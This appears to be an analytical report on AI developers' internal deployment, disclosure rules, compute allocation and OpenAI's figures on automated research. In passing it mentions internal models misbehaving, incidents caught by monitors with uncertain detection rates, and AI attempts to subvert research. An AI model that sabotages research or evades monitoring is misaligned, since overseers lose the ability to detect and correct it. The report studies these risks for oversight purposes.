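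Outside analysts expect companies to be less able to argue that a model lacks the means to do harm as models improve. A company could once say that its model lacked the skill to sabotage anything, but it will increasingly have to show that the model would not try or could not succeed. Analysts also ask companies to present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and to explain why they leave out any evidence.

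Delaney and colleagues propose more exact rules about timing than Charnock and colleagues do. A developer would first check whether a system posed more risk than anything it had already released, because the system was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a training method that made misalignment harder to rule out. If so, and if the system undermined the previous safety case, the developer would send its regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months. They designed these reports to satisfy laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, all of which leave companies considerable discretion over what the reports contain.

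Both proposals would give regulators the details and the public a redacted summary, and both call for quarterly updates, with earlier ones after important changes. Charnock and colleagues discuss the safety-case trigger favourably, but they would also require companies to report new privileged uses that an existing safety case covers.

They differ more over released models. Delaney and colleagues leave out a system that is no riskier than the company's public ones, so releasing a model without reducing its safeguards could remove its internal use from the reports. This makes sense for catching new dangers but is less useful for forecasting, because a released model may go on taking over more of the company's research. Charnock and colleagues would continue to count that work. But if released models are counted, the share of computing that goes to "internally deployed" models would not show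 how heavily a company relies on models nobody else has. A forecaster would need a separate figure for unreleased models.

If the 14-day rule had counted from first internal use, a regulator would have received a report on Mythos Preview by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Charnock and colleagues call for a report after any significant change but set no deadline in days. Stix and colleagues want companies to share a system card with selected officials before internal use begins, which here means before February 24. That timing would be the most useful for an official with the power to intervene. But the card would have been based mainly on the kind of short review that missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, so it would have needed an update within weeks.

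### Delay, summaries and confidential reports

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell regulators and auditors how an internal model relates to public ones, then tell the public after a short delay, which would protect product plans. How well this works depends on the length of the delay. If Anthropic had published this information 90 days after first using the model internally, it would have done so on May 25, nearly seven weeks after announcing the model. Forecasters would not have learned of the model any sooner, though they might still have learned how staff had used it. For a model that stayed internal for six months, as GPT-4 did, the same delay would have given them three months' warning.

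A developer can disclose a model promptly and still protect its plans by publishing only a summary. Anthropic could have said in February that its staff were using a model substantially stronger than Opus 4.6, without giving the model's name, size, training method or release date. Rivals would have learned something from this, but much less than they learned from the system card in April.

Disclosure would still put pressure on competitors. Charnock and colleagues call the added risk of racing minimal because transparency would improve oversight. Better oversight may well outweigh the pressure, but that doesn't show the pressure would be small. Their suggestion that companies share the most sensitive figures with regulators or outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements is a better answer. Disclosing Mythos Preview publicly in February would have moved up by six weeks the competitive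 shock that Anthropic itself caused in April. The case for secrecy is stronger when a company may never announce the model.

Anthropic removed some text from its public risk assessment of Mythos Preview. It gave the full text to an internal review team, and promised to share it with some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is only a modest check on what the company withholds, since Anthropic does not promise to follow the reviewers' advice, but it takes little effort and other companies could copy it.

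Charnock and colleagues have not estimated how many staff or how much money reporting would require. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Delaney and colleagues would limit the work by letting companies report only on their riskiest internal model, reuse recent test results and write short updates when little has changed. The extra work would probably be small for Anthropic, since it published more than 200 pages on Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale. A company with no formal requirements for internal deployment would have much more to do, but most of the work would be assessing its models, which it arguably should be doing anyway.

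Charnock and colleagues say a reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, and suggest that confidential reviews would make companies less defensive. Anthropic found its few dozen incidents because it was monitoring internal use. A competitor that monitored less would have fewer to report and could look safer. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking how much of its internal use each company monitors, and by treating a low count from a company that monitors poorly as missing data.

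### The items that would move a forecast

The most useful disclosure for forecasting AI progress is probably the date on which staff began using each major model, along with a rough comparison to the best public model. Charnock and colleagues include the comparison among their four priorities. They considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave that question lower priority. It deserves higher priority, because without a date a forecaster cannot tell how recent the progress behind a newly announced model is.

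Analysts also need measures of how much work the models do inside the company. Uncertainty about how much AI speeds up engineers was enough to move Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder by 20 months. Delaney and colleagues propose several figures that would help reduce this uncertainty, including the share of engineering tasks a model can complete in the company's own code, and spending on AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. No single figure would be enough, since a model might complete most tasks and still leave people with the ones that take longest.

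Forecasters of loss of control would learn more from evidence that safety had worsened from one internal model to the next, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and from incident counts published with the monitors' detection rate. A company that reports 36 incidents has had about 40 if its monitors catch 90% of them, and 72 if they catch half. Delaney and colleagues ask for both the misbehaviour log and the detection rate, though a rate measured on known kinds of misbehaviour may overstate how well the monitors catch new ones.

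Rules for staff and lists of prohibited uses would change few forecasts. They would be more useful to a regulator, who could compare them with the company's logs of its models' activity.

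## How developers divide their computing power: estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic

When a developer's staff use a model for their own work, they use chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. How a company divides its chips is a sign of what it will do next. Experiments lead to better algorithms, and final training runs turn those algorithms into new models. The amount of internal use indicates how much of the company's work AI is doing. Serving customers brings in revenue, which pays for more chips later.

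Forecasters would usually learn more if a company disclosed how it divides its compute than if it disclosed the total, even though growth in total compute has probably driven progress more than any change in how companies divide it. Outsiders already know OpenAI's total to within about 30%, but they know much less about how any company divides its compute.

### Two developers with the same total

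In a hypothetical example, Developers A and B each have 100 units of compute. A uses 60 for research and B uses 30. An analyst knows exactly how research compute turns into progress but knows only their total compute, so she assumes each developer uses 45 for research. At its actual pace, B will take 24 months to reach a certain milestone.

If progress is proportional to research compute, A will reach the milestone in 12 months. If progress instead rises with the square root of research compute, as in the simple economic model earlier where labour and compute matter equally, A will progress only 41% faster than B and take 17 months.

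| | Progress proportional to research compute | Progress rises with its square root |
|---|---|---|
| A's actual time | 12 months | 17 months |
| B's actual time | 24 months | 24 months |
| Analyst's forecast for both | 16 months | 19.6 months |
| Error for A | 4 months too late | 2.6 months too late |
| Error for B | 8 months too early | 4.4 months too early |

The square-root rule nearly halves the errors but doesn't remove them. Many risk forecasts concern the first company to reach a milestone, and in both cases the analyst predicts that company will get there later than it does. She would also miss a change of strategy. If B moved 30 units from serving customers to research, its total would stay at 100 while its pace doubled, or rose by 41% under the square-root rule.

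### From electrical power to chips

Outside analysts start by estimating a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier developers, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

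Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts of power capacity into a number of chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing up to about six months for installation. It divides the added power by the power that each type of chip and its server use, then converts the chips to H100 equivalents by their arithmetic speed. It also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million.

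The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate that it had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had reason to understate a competitor's capacity. Epoch AI converts this figure to 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or used different accounting. Epoch AI's count of chips at the Amazon data centres that serve Anthropic is consistent with a total above one million.

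Even Google DeepMind's total computing power is uncertain, because Google also uses its chips for advertising, search and cloud customers, and outsiders can't see how it divides them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, but the share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

### Dividing OpenAI's spending

Epoch AI first estimated OpenAI's split for 2024, using press reports of documents that investors had seen that September. These put spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference (running models, mostly for customers). They also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion. It couldn't tell how OpenAI separated research from training, so it combined them into $5 billion for research and development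 (R&D), or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

The two-year guess has little effect on the estimate. Counting one year's cost instead puts R&D at 69% of the total, and counting three years' puts it at 77%. A bigger weakness is that the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, and values near the middle give about $400 million. With OpenAI's other models, the total came to roughly $500 million. About 90% of R&D spending therefore went to other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

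Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

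The compute used in a final training run is thus a poor measure of a company's research effort, though people discussing legal thresholds for training compute often consider only that run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's estimates extends OpenAI's split to 2025.

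| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on cloud compute | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Research and training | $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Share for research and training | 74% | about half |
| H100 equivalents at year end (90% interval) | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

Total spending grew 2.4-fold, but spending on research and training grew only 1.6-fold. An analyst who used the total as a proxy for research and training would have overestimated the growth factor by half. The 1.6-fold figure is sensitive to the 2025 split, which is approximate. Spending on research and training grew 1.3-fold if it was 40% of the 2025 total, and nearly doubled if it was 60%.

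Outsiders know even less about changes within a year. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference spending rose and fell with its revenue, and so estimated that the company spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025. The assumption is sensible for studying profits, but risk forecasters can't use the estimate to tell whether OpenAI moved chips from customers to research that autumn, which is what they would most want to know. A two-way split between R&D and inference also doesn't show how much compute staff use when they give their own work to a model.

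### How much compute Anthropic used to train Mythos Preview

Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of experimental compute Tadepalli used, speculated that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with around 10²⁷ operations. He based the figure on the company's overall supply of compute, and it roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute.

Knowing a developer's total computing power doesn't narrow down the size of a training run much. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 30% of that speed, the fleet that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 33 days if it did nothing else. In a 100-day run, a tenth of the fleet would perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations and half of it would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷. That fivefold difference is larger than the uncertainty about the fleet's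 size, since the top of Epoch AI's interval is only about twice the bottom. The run's dates also matter, because the fleet grew nearly sixfold during 2025.

A model's price also gives a clue to how much compute its training used. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, and suggests that it may be about five times as large. Training a model five times as large takes about five times the compute if the amount of data stays the same, and about 25 times if the data also grows fivefold. But a high price may also reflect a shortage of chips or a wide profit margin.

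Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Todd thinks the two most plausible explanations are an unusually large training run and chance. If a large training run caused the jump, it would have brought forward some future progress, because Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its training compute that quickly. Fast progress would be more likely to continue if better algorithms were the cause. Anthropic could help outsiders distinguish between these causes by publishing the ratio of Mythos Preview's training compute to that of Opus 4.6, without giving either total.

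### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, replaced some of these inferences with the company's own accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion.

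*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that compute spending went to R&D and gives an estimate of less than a third for serving customers. If those were the only two uses, R&D took more than two thirds, well above OpenAI's half in 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and the companies may define R&D differently. Anthropic also pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to its models, which OpenAI did not do in 2025. Counting that compute makes Anthropic's R&D share lower than it would be under OpenAI's method, so this accounting difference can't explain the gap.

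Spending then rose sharply. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) compares that 4x annual growth with 3x at OpenAI.

Dollar figures overstate how much compute Anthropic gained in the third quarter. TMTPost says the $9.9 billion included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost markedly more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. At a hypothetical premium of 50%, the $9.9 billion would have bought only as much compute as $8.2 billion at long-term prices.

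Even so, the increase makes more plausible Tadepalli's suspicion that faster growth in compute for experiments explains some of the acceleration METR found. The third-quarter total would also fit with Anthropic using most of the new chips to serve customers. The reported totals and the broad split don't show how much compute went to experiments, final training runs or staff's own use of Claude.

The filing also lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of November 10, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic expected to incur about half of this by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the stated total.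 Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

These contracts give little information about how Anthropic will use the chips. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That suggests research will keep a large share of the computing power, but Anthropic can still shift chips to serving customers if demand is strong.

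### Why investors and risk analysts need different figures

American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to provide audited accounts, describe its business and main risks, explain known trends that could affect its results, and file its important contracts. Beyond the items listed on the form, the main test is whether information is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company may black out contract terms that are not material and that it keeps confidential.

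Risk analysts often care about changes that matter little to investors. If Anthropic moved $1 billion from final training runs to experiments, its R&D expense and profit would stay the same, but its algorithms might improve faster. Sometimes both groups care about the same information, as when Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Companies also have some freedom in how they classify costs, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy or adequacy. Still, audited accounts are better evidence than a competitor's memo, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. A company that stays private has no such duty to the public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached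 the public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Nearly half of the $34 billion in costs in those accounts went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but the payments do not show how OpenAI used the chips.

Regulators saw Anthropic's figures well before forecasters did. On June 1, almost five months before its public filing, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft. A company must make such drafts public at least 15 days before it starts presenting its shares to investors. Because this deadline depends on when the company sells its shares, it doesn't limit how long forecasters may have to wait.

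### Bands, delays and confidential reports

Developers have better reasons to hide some parts of the split than others. A sudden rise in the share for final training runs could warn rivals of a coming model, a danger Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The results of experiments are even more valuable, because a competitor who learns what worked could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost, as Denain and Wu point out. The overall share for R&D reveals neither, and Anthropic has already given investors an indication of it. Publishing that share might still encourage racing if rivals saw it climb.

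A company could report its research share in bands 25 percentage points wide. In the invented example, A would report 50 to 75% and B 25 to 50%. An analyst using the middle of each band would estimate A's research compute at 62.5 units and B's at 37.5. If progress is proportional to research compute, her error about A's pace would fall from 25% to 4%, and her error about B's from 50% to 25%. Under the square-root rule, the errors would fall from 13% to 2% and from 22% to 12%. The main drawback is that B could go from 30 to 48 units without leaving its band, which might speed up its research by as much as 60%. Narrower bands would reveal more of these shifts but also give rivals more to react to.

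A three-month delay would also do little harm to forecasts, because shares seem to change more slowly than totals. OpenAI's R&D share fell by about 24 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, or six points a quarter if the change was steady. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, which is equivalent to 41% a quarter. Forecasters could combine a slightly old share with a current estimate of the total. This would work badly if a company suddenly moved most of its chips to automated research, so companies should report large shifts sooner, at least to a regulator.

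Developers could give a regulator the exact split of their computing power in confidence, including internal use and the timing of large training runs. This would help forecasters only if the regulator published something, such as the average split across the industry. If only two companies reported, each could use its own figures and the average to work out the other's. With five companies, each could work out only the average of the other four.

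Any such rule would also need common definitions. If one company counted its staff's use of models as research and another counted it as inference, their reported shares would differ even if they used their chips in the same way.

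## How much AI research is automated: the figures OpenAI published

Giving AI agents more chips speeds up research only if the agents can do a useful part of the work. In 2026, OpenAI published two sets of figures on how much they do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on September 6, and a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18.

### How often the agents finished a task

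OpenAI explained its grading method in September. It studied real sessions in which members of its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, gave work to coding agents. It sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and left off its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

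The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports most of the October values below, and the August values come from OpenAI's first post.

| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
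| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

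Spending grew much faster than success. The median researcher's use of agents quadrupled in about two months, which is consistent with Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, since list prices include a profit margin.

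These success rates are low compared with test results. METR's tests gave recent models a time horizon of about a working week, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Part of the gap may come from older models in OpenAI's sample, or from errors in its time estimates. Real research tasks also tend to be less clearly specified than test tasks, and often require knowledge of the company's own systems. A forecaster who applied METR's figure directly to OpenAI's research would have overestimated the length of task its agents could handle by a factor of about ten.

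### What the success rates leave open

OpenAI's researchers changed what they asked agents to do between March and October, so better agents may explain only part of the rise in the success rate. For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks in both months, and researchers went from delegating only coding in March to delegating 39% monitoring and 61% coding in October, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%.

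The real change was probably less extreme, but OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs had grown notably by August. The researchers had also begun to delegate more high-level work, which would have lowered the success rate. OpenAI could let outsiders separate these effects by publishing monthly success rates and task counts for each type and length of task. An analyst could then calculate what the October rate would have been if the mix of tasks had been the same as in March.

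The rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so 46% is not the automated share of OpenAI's research. Anthropic estimates such a share for its own AI research and development, and puts the part led by Claude at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The two companies' percentages measure different things, so analysts can't use them to tell which company has automated more.

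A success rate also doesn't measure how much time the agents save. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task that takes half an hour to explain to an agent and check afterwards. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. At a 23% success rate, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, so she is only 7% faster. At 46%, she spends 2.1 hours and is 42% faster. If explaining and checking take an hour instead, the gain at 46% falls to 15%. She may save more time if she can work on something else while the agent runs or if its failed attempts are useful, and less if she misses its mistakes.

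In OpenAI's September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A brief correction and an hour of rewriting would each count as one intervention, though they take very different amounts of human effort. OpenAI could measure some of that difference from its session logs.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

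OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. It warned that progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The increase in experiments might also reflect OpenAI's larger supply of compute.

A simple formula shows how a bottleneck limits the gain. If coding takes up a share *c* of research time and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, research becomes

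1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

times as fast. When coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, the result is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed.

Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code per contributor to argue that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast. That figure measures the amount of code, not the speed of coding. In the bottleneck formula, every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code, so code output would also rise only 1.8-fold and could never more than double. An eightfold rise means either that researchers can benefit from more code per idea, for instance by testing more variations, or that much of the new code has little value.

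Kwa first assumed that research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. He also tried versions in which code replaces other work more or less easily, each of which has to reproduce the eightfold rise in code. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, these versions give the following results.

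| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time on it, but AI must have sped up coding enormously to explain how much code they produce. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers then spend more time on it.

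The estimate is much more sensitive to how useful the code is. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as wordy as its old code, which is near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and researchers are 2.1 times as fast. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Under those assumptions, there is 2.7 times as much useful code and researchers are 1.6 times as fast.

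Other critics doubted that people divide their time as efficiently as Kwa's model assumes. Engineers may write extra code because they enjoy working with AI, or because managers can easily count it. One engineer replied that his team now tests product ideas more easily but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa considers these problems real but unlikely to bring the speed-up below a factor of two on their own. His argument seems stronger as a case against a strict bottleneck than as an estimate of the speed-up, because modest changes to the value of the code can halve the amount that counts.

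Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that, if compute stays fixed, overall progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold speed-up of researchers then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast (the bottleneck formula gives the same figure by coincidence), and a 1.6-fold speed-up makes it 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic could narrow this range with little effort. One reader proposed having an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human-written and AI-written code. If the AI could delete much more of the AI-written code, the eightfold figure would need to be reduced substantially.

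### The record of pretraining loss

Measuring the models directly avoids the problem of valuing code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models going back to 2022 (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

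Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and averages the results:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token *i*. A lower loss means better prediction. Reversing the logarithm turns the loss into a typical probability, e^−*L*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37%), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

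In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used this record to calculate how fast loss was falling, which OpenAI had not published. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The researchers plotted loss against release date and fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

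Forecasters can use these rates to estimate when OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. That would take about five or six months from the model with a loss of 0.76 at the recent rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. Forecasters can't check the trend in OpenAI's success rates this way, because two data points, for March and October, don't show whether the improvement was steady or sudden.

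But a sevenfold change in this rate doesn't mean that AI progress is seven times as fast. The earlier rate is so low that small errors in it change the ratio a lot. If the true rate had been 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five. A straight line also fits the early years poorly. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.5 in 2026. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's best base model to date would see an improvement in early 2025, a pause of more than a year, and then rapid gains.

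OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. That difference equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so an uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. The test sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

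Even a perfectly measured loss would not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Conversely, a sharp improvement in loss may have less effect on what a finished model can do. METR has pointed out that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two capability indices do not. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026, in Swedish).

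The cause is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It also had much more compute by then. On this account, the recent rate reflects a backlog and should slow once that backlog is used up. If AI agents are producing the improvements, the rate could continue or increase. OpenAI's researchers gave some support to both views in the November post. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

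Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates. As with Mythos Preview, this would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. OpenAI would need to publish only the ratios of training compute between models. Outsiders would still have to work out whether people or AI systems found the better methods.

### Fourteen measures, and how many OpenAI supplies

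Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and the effects of that automation. They also say who should collect the measures they consider relatively neglected. Sometimes only part of a measure is neglected. For example, developers already publish many test scores but rarely compare progress on safety research with progress on making models more capable.

| Measure | Who should work on it, if neglected | In OpenAI's two posts |
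|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Companies | Partly: success on real tasks, with no separate figure for safety |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies | No |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Not listed as neglected | No |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Not listed as neglected | No |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance | Not listed as neglected | No |
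| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies; outside groups to design surveys | Yes |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies and governments; outside groups to design surveys | Barely: planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies; outside groups to build tracking software | Yes |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Companies | No |
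| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies and governments | One incident, but no count |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies and outside groups | No |
| Division of compute among research activities | Companies, governments and outside groups | Partly: changes in some training work |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Companies and governments | Partly: agent use compared with labour costs |
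| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | No |

OpenAI has published much more about how it uses AI than about how it checks the AI's work. A forecaster can learn from its posts that agents are handling more and longer tasks, but a regulator would also want to know how often bad work gets past review. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and fail at 540, and reviewers catch 95% of the failures, leaving 27 undetected. If researchers delegate four times as many tasks and nothing else changes, 108 failures will go undetected. The number of undetected failures could rise even if OpenAI published a better success rate every quarter.

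Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together for this reason. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work were increasing. Defect rates are among the most laborious figures to collect, because someone has to trace each fault to the work and the level of review that produced it. A list of what agents may do without approval would take much less effort to compile, and an overseer could act on it immediately.

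### Choosing what to publish and when

Chan and colleagues warn that companies may omit weak results or report them selectively. A company that tracks many measures can do this without publishing a false number. If it tracks ten unrelated measures, each equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that at least three rise by chance is 95%.

OpenAI had reasons to show that automation was advancing quickly. It sells coding agents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the company published its September figures three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend. Advertising a product and warning about risk usually call for different claims, but here figures that show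 rapid change help with both.

OpenAI did publish some unflattering results, including the 25% success rate and researchers' complaints about "AI slop". The bigger problem for forecasters is that it changed what it reported between the two posts. The September analysis of success covered January to July and showed human interventions separately. The November headline compared March with October and counted only unaided successes. The new measure is probably better, but a company that can choose its measure and starting month each time can make an uneven trend look smooth. OpenAI could avoid suspicion of this by listing its measures in advance and publishing all of them every quarter, including those that got worse.

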